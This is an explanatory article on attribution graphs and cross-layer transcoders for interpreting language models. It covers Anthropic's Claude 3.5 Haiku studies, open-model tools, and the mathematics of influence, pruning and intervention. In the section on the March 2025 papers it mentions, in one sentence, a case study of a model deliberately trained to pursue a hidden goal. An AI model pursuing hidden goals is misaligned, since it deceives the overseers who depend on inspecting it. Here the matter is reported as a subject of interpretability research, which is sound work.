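# Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku and their reproduction in open models

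## Background: what was studied, in which models, and when

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at a particular output. Its nodes stand for units of activity inside the model, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as "Texas", and its edges show how strongly one unit affects another. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced these graphs in March 2025 and applied them mostly to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic has not published that model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. In May 2025 it released code that generates the same kind of graph for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a neural network do.

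This history raises three questions. What did the graphs show in Claude? What have researchers found in open models, using graphs or other methods? If a result exists only for Claude, why is that the case?

### How a transformer produces one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, picks a token (here "Austin"), adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Each run of the model is called a forward pass. This procedure doesn't require a model to represent anything beyond the next token, so evidence that a model plans ahead attracted a lot of interest.

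Claude, Gemma and Llama are all transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. An "18-layer" model has 18 of these blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layer, which processes information within each position using many simple units called neurons. In the Dallas example, an attention layer can carry information from the position of "Dallas" to the position of "is", where an MLP layer can then process it.

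Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out in two equations for block $l$ and token position $t$:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(\mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, \mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

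$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The sum in the first line runs over the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Each head has access to the current position and all earlier ones. Researchers call the running vector $\mathbf{x}$ the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have written. Attribution graphs rely on this property, which makes it meaningful to ask how much of a later result came from a given earlier contribution.

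### Why single neurons are hard to read

Studying an MLP layer by finding out what each neuron responds to often fails because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. According to the index of the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, the company studied superposition in toy models in September 2022 and used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of readable features from a one-layer transformer in October 2023.

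A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activity at one location in the model. It takes the activity vector $\mathbf{h}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ rules out negative values. Training pushes $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ towards $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping nearly all entries of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a feature. The list $\mathbf{z}$ is much longer than $\mathbf{h}$, often 32 times longer or more according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which leaves room for each concept to have a feature of its own. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages of text on which it is most active and look for what they have in common.

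Sparse autoencoders can list which concepts are present at a given point in a model, but they are much less help in explaining how the model computes one concept from another. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Researchers can measure the link between the two features on one input, but the result may not hold for the next. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. A test on one sentence might show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

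### Transcoders, and the first circuits in open models

A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder but a different training target. From the input of an MLP layer it has to predict that layer's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A transcoder that predicts well can stand in for the MLP layer, and the thousands of neurons drop out of the analysis. What remains between two features at the same token position is a product of two factors:

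$$z_i \times (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of the earlier feature on this prompt, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the vector it writes into the residual stream, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the vector that determines what the later feature responds to. The bracket depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. A similar formula, which also includes the attention score as a factor, covers effects from one token position to another.

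Two other groups had proposed transcoders without pursuing them. Dunefsky and colleagues trained them on GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, three open models that are tiny by current standards. To test whether the features were readable, they mixed 50 transcoder features with 50 sparse autoencoder features from the same layer of Pythia-410M and judged each without knowing which method had produced it. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The sample is too small to rank the two methods, but there is no sign that transcoder features are harder to read. The team then traced circuits, which are small parts of the network that each account for one behaviour. They started from a feature of interest, found the earlier features that contributed most to it, kept the strongest and repeated the step. Dunefsky and colleagues had therefore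 worked out the core of the later graph method on open models by 2024.

### The two papers of 27 March 2025

Anthropic's team published two papers on the same day. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the attribution graph method, mainly on 18L, an 18-layer research model that was pretrained to predict text but not trained further to be an assistant. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024 and which was then its lightweight production model. The case studies in the second paper include two-step factual recall, rhyming verse, arithmetic, refusals and invented answers. One of them examines a different model, which colleagues had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal.

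Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs follow essentially the same logic as those of Dunefsky's team. Their main change was the cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to their own layer and to all later ones. They also added an interactive viewer, a more global way of pruning the graph, and nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. They worked at a new scale too, using up to 10 million features for 18L and up to 30 million for Haiku.

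Anthropic's researchers did not claim that their approach was indispensable, and expected that per-layer transcoders or even raw neurons would also yield insights. Later work by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, supports them on neurons. It argues that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, at the output of the MLP layer, where the contributions of all neurons are already mixed together. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, measuring the neurons' own activity was alone enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when the team set every other neuron to its average value. Template sentences about grammar are an easy case, and a small circuit is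 not necessarily readable. But the team also repeated Anthropic's city-state-capital example with neurons and obtained analogous results, so the reasons to use transcoders are now convenience and clarity more than necessity.

### From the papers to the open tools

The open work followed quickly:

- 29 May 2025: Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library, circuit-tracer, by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows program. The first examples came from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Decode Research added a public interface on its website Neuronpedia.
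- 6 August 2025: Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, published a joint survey of the replications so far. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced open cross-layer transcoders alongside it.
- 9 November 2025: the paper on the library appeared. Hanna and colleagues reported that it could handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open work had stopped at 2 billion.
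- 19 December 2025: Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, with transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.
- 28 January 2026: Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced a version of circuit-tracer that accepts any model in the widely used Transformers software library, provided the user writes a short mapping.
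- February and March 2026: *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that takes images as well as text, Gemma-3-4b-it, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) offered a library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale.
- April 2026: *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer to study planning. In the same month Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also explain attention, a method from the OpenMOSS group.
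- August and September 2026: *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automated the labelling and grouping of features, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared a model's graphs before and after an edit to one of its stored facts.

The tools therefore now support much larger models than they did at first, but research has been slower to move to those models. The public version of *Circuit-Diff* works only with Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in the first release. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses one model and 15 reference graphs. Some of the effort has also gone into other methods. The posts that Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists for May to July 2026 are mainly about these, including natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens.

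### Why a result may exist only for Claude

Smaller models may lack the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues lean toward this explanation in the joint survey, where they describe the mechanisms in small models as often less "exciting" than those in Haiku and call Gemma-2-2B a relatively weak model. If size is the explanation, the mechanism should appear in larger open models. Failing to find it in one small model is weaker evidence of its absence than it seems, because the method often misses mechanisms that exist. In the case-study paper, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, even on Haiku with their best transcoder.

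To train a transcoder, or to change a feature and observe the effect, a researcher needs access to the model's internal activity, and only Anthropic has that access for Haiku. Independent groups therefore can't repeat the Haiku experiments as they stand, whatever their resources. This explains why there are no outside checks on Haiku itself, but not why there is no similar finding in Gemma or Llama, whose internal activity anyone can access.

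The remaining possibility is that nobody has looked, since the search can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,844 hours, some 18 times as long. Until late 2025, a group that wanted to search for a Haiku mechanism in a larger open model would usually have had to train its own transcoder first, and the ready-made transcoders for Gemma 3 are less than a year old. There can also be evidence for a mechanism without an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues cite an earlier study that used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names, and changed the model's answers by altering those features.

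## How an attribution graph is built and tested

Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder once for each model and can then build a graph for any prompt. To build one, they replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features, compute how strongly the active features affect one another and the output, drop the weak connections, and group features with similar roles. Finally, they change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

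Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on 18L with an invented organisation. The model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", at 99% probability. Since the organisation doesn't exist, the model probably hasn't memorised the acronym, so the graph should show how it assembles the letters from the words in the name.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder has its own set of features for each MLP layer. Each feature has one encoder vector, which determines what the feature responds to, and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. For example, a feature at layer 5 has decoder vectors for layer 5 and every later layer.

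Let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activities of that layer's features are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ contains the encoder vectors of all features at layer $\ell$. Multiplying it by $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ gives one number per feature, called its preactivation. JumpReLU sets every preactivation below a threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are, so a weak match between the residual stream and a feature has no effect.

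The transcoder then predicts the output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ of the model's own MLP at layer $\ell$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. A per-layer transcoder would have only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. In the cross-layer version, the prediction for layer 10 sums contributions from the features of layers 1 to 10, and training adjusts all of them together.

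Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the predicted and true MLP outputs, added up over all $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2$$

The other is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most features inactive on any given token:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

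$N$ is the number of features per layer, and $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activity of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector. The constant $\lambda$ has the same role as in the earlier transcoder loss, and the constant $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

The function tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and then flattens out just below 1. If $c$ times the decoder length equals 1, the penalty is about $0.1\lambda$ for an activity of 0.1, $0.76\lambda$ for an activity of 1, and almost $\lambda$ for activities of both 3 and 10. Because the penalty barely grows once a feature is clearly active, it comes close to counting active features. The penalty that Dunefsky's team used for their transcoders grows in proportion to activity, so it also pushes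 strong activities down. The formula includes the decoder length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activities tiny and decoder vectors huge.

### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

To get the replacement model, researchers run the original model but compute the transcoder features at the input of each MLP layer and overwrite that layer's output with $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$. The attention layers work as usual.

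Small errors build up in such a run because the transcoder was trained on residual streams from the original model, but in the replacement model it receives residual streams already altered by its own earlier errors. With the largest transcoder for 18L, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy cases. The 50% match is a good result for a model with none of its original MLP layers, but on the other half of these prompts, an explanation of the replacement model would explain a different answer from the original's.

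Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. They then make two additions to the replacement model:

- They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model divides a vector to keep its size in check) at their recorded values.
- At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant.

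The local replacement model exactly matches the original model's output and all its internal activity on this prompt. The added constants guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence for the method. Even with a very poor transcoder, the match would be exact, because the constants would supply nearly everything the transcoder failed to reproduce.

Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a function near one point. The line $2x - 1$ matches the curve $x^2$ in value and slope at $x = 1$, but at $x = 3$ the line gives 5 and the curve gives 9. Likewise, the local replacement model agrees with the original on the recorded run but may respond differently when researchers change a feature. The team uses "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean the degree to which the two models respond alike, which only experiments on the original model can establish.

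### Why freezing makes the effects linear

An effect is linear if doubling the cause doubles the effect and the effects of two causes add up. Without linearity, there is no single correct answer to how much each cause contributed. For instance, if an output is the product of two inputs, any division of credit between them depends on an arbitrary rule.

A transformer is nonlinear in three places. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing vectors, and the weights depend nonlinearly on those vectors. Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its size, so changing one part rescales all the others. The neurons in an MLP layer respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

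Freezing the attention scores and the normalisation denominators makes attention and normalisation linear. With constant scores, a head multiplies the vector at each earlier position by its score and by a fixed matrix, then adds up the results. Normalisation becomes multiplication by a fixed number. The transcoder features replace the MLP neurons, and the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. A feature's preactivation is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier features, from the tokens and from the added constants.

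Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what an attention head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended where it did. In the acronym example, "National" has very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly shapes the attention patterns, an effect the method can't detect. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add these explanations to the graphs.

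### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens. The team includes the most probable tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, with a maximum of 10. Usually one or two are enough.
- Feature nodes stand for a feature that is active at a particular token position. The same feature at two positions gives two nodes.
- Token nodes stand for the vectors with which the tokens of the prompt enter the model.
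- Error nodes stand for the constants in the local replacement model, that is, for the part of each MLP output that the features fail to reconstruct.

Edges run from token, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. An error node has no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there without an explanation.

The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activity multiplied by a virtual weight:

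$$r_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, \mathbf{e}_t$$

The source feature is at layer $\ell_s$ and the target is at layer $\ell_t$. The vector $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is what the source writes to layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ carries a vector from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$, summing over all the routes between them. The residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while each attention head on a route multiplies it by the frozen attention score and the head's fixed matrix. The formula sums over $\ell$ because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and the target receives everything the feature wrote below it.

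The weight is called "virtual" because the original model doesn't store it. It is calculated from the transcoder's vectors, the model's attention matrices and the frozen patterns. The formula includes only paths that don't pass through another feature, so if "Digital" activates "say D" and "say D" raises the output "DAG", the graph shows two edges in a row.

Because everything between features is linear, the preactivation $h_t$ of a target feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

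$$h_t = \sum_{s} r_{s \to t}$$

Software computes the edges one target node at a time, working backwards from the target to every node before it. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of active features. On a long prompt, the team starts at the output and repeatedly expands the nodes with the most influence so far, which avoids computing edges that won't be examined.

A real feature usually has many small incoming edges. In the acronym graph, the strongest inputs to one feature that promotes "DA" are a feature for the word "digital" (0.098), a feature for "analyses" (0.083) and the error node for layer 12 (0.071). The feature also has dozens of weaker inputs, some of them negative. Even in this successful example, an error node is among the main causes of an important feature.

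### From edges to influence

An edge represents only a direct effect, but most of the important effects in a graph pass through several nodes. To measure how much a node contributes in total, Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence matrix.

They replace every edge weight with its absolute value and then scale the incoming edges of each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of $A$ give the strength of one-step connections, those of $A^2$ the strength of all two-step paths, those of $A^3$ the strength of all three-step paths, and so on. Their sum is

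$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each entry of $B$ is the combined strength of all paths between two nodes, and the strength of a path is the product of its edges. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row. If the graph has several output nodes, the team averages their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

A small constructed example shows how this works. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and that its graph has just three features and one error node. The numbers are invented:

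- The edges into "say Austin" are 3 from "Texas", 1 from "capital" and 1 from the error node.
- The edges into the output "Austin" are 1 from "Texas" and 3 from "say Austin".

After scaling, the edges into "say Austin" are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the edges into the output are 0.25 and 0.75. The influence of each node on the output follows:

| Node | Direct path | Path through "say Austin" | Influence |
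|---|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.75 | none | 0.75 |
| "Texas" | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.70 |
| "capital" | none | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Error node | none | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

"Texas" has a direct edge of only 0.25, but its influence is almost as large as that of "say Austin" because most of its effect comes through the longer path. A ranking by direct edges would badly underrate "Texas".

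Influence measures how much a node matters but ignores the direction of its effect. If the direct edge from "Texas" to the output were −1 instead of 1, the influence of "Texas" would still be 0.70, even though its two paths would have opposite effects on the output. To see whether a feature raises or lowers the chance of a token, a researcher has to look at the original signed edges.

### Two scores for how much a graph explains

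Every path to the output starts at either a token or an error node. Only paths that start at a token are explained all the way from prompt to answer, because what an error node contributes is unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from tokens. If "Texas" and "capital" in the example get all their input from tokens, then tokens account for 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the influence, and the replacement score is 0.85. The remaining 0.15 comes from the error node.

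The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. In the example, "say Austin" gets a fifth of its input from the error node, while the output, "Texas" and "capital" get none. If the output has weight 1 and the other nodes are weighted by their influence, the average over these four nodes is about 0.94.

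The two scores differ most when paths are long. If every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.80 at any depth, but a chain of five such steps keeps only about a third of its strength when traced back to the tokens. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score and a low replacement score, meaning that most individual steps are explained but few paths are explained from end to end.

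### Pruning

Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning makes the graph small enough for a person to study.

The algorithm first ranks the nodes by influence on the output and keeps the highest ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then recomputes influence on the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying the scaled edge by the influence of the node it leads to. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. In the constructed example, the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" scores 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. The edge from "Texas" to the output scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, because an output node has a weight of 1.

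With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand. Their graphs for another invented name, the International Advanced Security Group, give an idea of the trade-off. The scores treat removed nodes as errors:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
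|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers its completeness by 0.17. The open library by Hanna and colleagues has the same defaults: 0.8 for nodes, 0.98 for edges, and up to 10 output tokens that cover 95% of the probability. Graphs of Claude and of open models are comparable in this respect if users keep these defaults.

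### Labels and supernodes

The features in a pruned graph are only numbered, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. Features in the earliest and latest layers are the easiest to interpret. Early layers contain many input features, which respond to particular words. For example, one is active on "digital" and "digitize". Late layers contain many output features, which raise the probability of particular tokens. Researchers label these "say X".

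Such labels can mislead a reader about how specific a feature is. In the training text, the "say DAG" feature from the acronym graph is also active just before the letters "dag" in "Aquadag", a coating material, and "Riksdag", the Swedish parliament. Features in the middle layers take more interpretation. One responds to the first letters of an unfinished acronym after an opening bracket, and another to the start of acronyms with D as their second letter. Ameisen and colleagues report that they made numerous mistakes when they labelled arithmetic features from text examples alone. They could correct these mistakes by checking each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete list exists for a feature about, say, harmful requests.

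Several features often do nearly the same job. In the acronym graph, three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. On this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The team combines such features into a supernode by hand. To calculate the edge between two supernodes, the team adds up the edges from all members of the source group to each member of the target group, then averages these sums, giving more weight to target members that get more of their input from outside their group.

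Ideally, the members of a supernode should promote one another and have effects of the same sign on later nodes. Beyond that, the grouping depends on what the researcher wants to explain. For example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode in another 18L graph includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The team tried several automatic ways of grouping and found none that covered all the cases they needed. They didn't measure how coherent their groups are, but readers can judge this from the published feature examples. The diagrams in the two Anthropic papers therefore contain a good deal of human selection. The underlying edges are computed, but a different researcher might group the same nodes differently.

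### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. To test a claim such as "the word 'Group' supplies the G in DAG", researchers change the relevant features in the original model and observe the result.

For this, researchers need a way to change a cross-layer feature. Running the model and adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vectors at every layer it writes to can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of what happens at layer 3 may be a reaction to what happened at layer 2. If the researchers change layer 2, layer 3 already reacts by itself, and adding the vector for layer 3 counts that reaction again. Over many layers the excess can become large.

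Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer.
2. Choose a last layer $\ell$ for the intervention and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the feature's activity.
3. Run the model again. Up to layer $\ell$, replace each MLP output with the recorded one plus $(M - 1)$ times what the feature originally wrote to that layer.
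4. After layer $\ell$, let the MLP layers compute as usual, and observe the later features and the output.

Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature, and $M = -1$ reverses it. The MLP outputs are already fixed within the chosen range, so no effect is counted twice. The attention patterns keep their recorded values throughout.

When the team reversed the "Group" supernode, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" and "DAN" at 4% and 3%. The model still used the letters from "Digital" and "Analytics" but dropped the G, as expected from the graph.

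In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features affect the output mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are at layer 13 and above. An intervention on "Analytics" should therefore lose its effect if the range of fixed layers extends far enough to cover these later features, since they can no longer react. The team found this as they moved the last layer in that range upwards. The result is more persuasive than the change in the output alone, because it depends on where in the model the intermediate steps take place.

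A graph can also be wrong about which parts are independent of each other. 18L completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65%, and the graph for this prompt has two parallel paths. One leads from "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode affected the output strongly and the other supernode less, which fits the parallel structure.

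Ameisen and colleagues point out that some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is nearly automatic. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the probability of a token. With attention frozen, fixed linear weights determine A's direct effect on B, so suppressing A will nearly always reduce B. The responses of C and the token are a more informative test because they depend on how the original MLP layers react.

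Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the settings for an intervention. In the acronym study, the team picked the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output for each supernode. They also varied the strength. Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect, and they had to set it to negative five times its original activity to see a clear one. It plausibly needed a stronger intervention than "say D_" because it contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six. A successful intervention shows that a mechanism can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much the mechanism contributes under normal conditions. The team describes its results as generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

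In an alternative called iterative patching, the researcher recomputes the features at each layer of the range so they respond to the change. This captures more of a feature's total effect. But errors accumulate with each translation into features and back, and it is harder to tell which edge the experiment has tested.

### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

To find out what the cross-layer design adds, Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on 18L with 10 million features each. They published pairs of example graphs with the following values:

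| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The path lengths come from graphs for an analogy about capital cities, and the two scores come from graphs for a sentence about telephone interviews with patent examiners. These figures are single examples, not averages across prompts. But the team also found, over a larger set of prompts, that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change in method.

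Average path length is the mean number of edges between the tokens and the output, weighted by the strength of each path. In the constructed Austin example, two-edge paths have a total strength of 0.25 and three-edge paths have a total strength of 0.60, which gives an average of 2.7. Shorter paths are easier to follow because each additional edge adds another feature to interpret.

Per-layer graphs are longer largely because models write the same information at several layers. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so information from an early layer fades in comparison unless later layers write it again. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven features that all stand for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph replaces them with only layer 1 features,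 which write directly to all later layers. A long path is also fragile, because a researcher can't trace it back past a feature that the transcoder lacks.

The scores in the table fit this explanation. The two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness score, so they explain about the same share of each node's inputs. If about 80% survives each step for cross-layer transcoders and 78% for the other kind, then 2.3 steps leave 0.60 and 3.7 steps leave 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. This calculation is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that cross-layer transcoders score higher mainly because their paths have fewer steps, and much less because each step is more accurate.

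The cross-layer graph's simplicity is an advantage only if the steps it leaves out don't occur in the original model. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then features for the city and the country strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening, so it is the less faithful of the two if the process also occurs in the original model, as it may. Cross-layer transcoders also need many more decoder vectors, though the team found them at least as good as per-layer ones for the same training compute.

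The graphs for Haiku use cross-layer transcoders, but the library by Hanna and colleagues lists only per-layer transcoders for the Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 families, which include the larger of the dense open models. A graph of Gemma 3 is therefore likely to look longer and less complete than a graph of Haiku, even if the two models solve the problem in the same way.

### Global weights

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. Researchers would also like to know how features are connected in general. A starting point is the prompt-independent factor that Dunefsky and colleagues had already separated from a feature's activity. For features that write to several layers, it becomes

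$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\ell},\; \mathbf{e}_t \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Ameisen and colleagues use $V_{st}$ as a global weight, which covers only the part of an edge that travels straight along the residual stream, without passing through an attention head.

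Many of these weights are meaningless. Millions of features share one residual stream, so their vectors must overlap, and two features can have a large global weight even though they are never active together. The team calls this interference. For example, the strongest connections of a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games include features for car design, peptides and electric cars. The researchers examined a sample of features on about 150 million tokens of text and found that a substantial share of even the largest positive weights linked features that were never active at the same time.

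One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a_t\,a_s\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a_t\right]}\, V_{st}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a large body of text, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. After this correction, the game feature's strongest connections include features for Texas Hold'em, billiards, sudoku and ultimate frisbee. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because features that are active in the same texts tend to have related meanings whether or not one affects the other. Many connections with a high corrected value have a tiny original weight, so their high values come mostly from the statistics about shared activity. The correction also misses inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is never active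 together with it, and their connection drops out.

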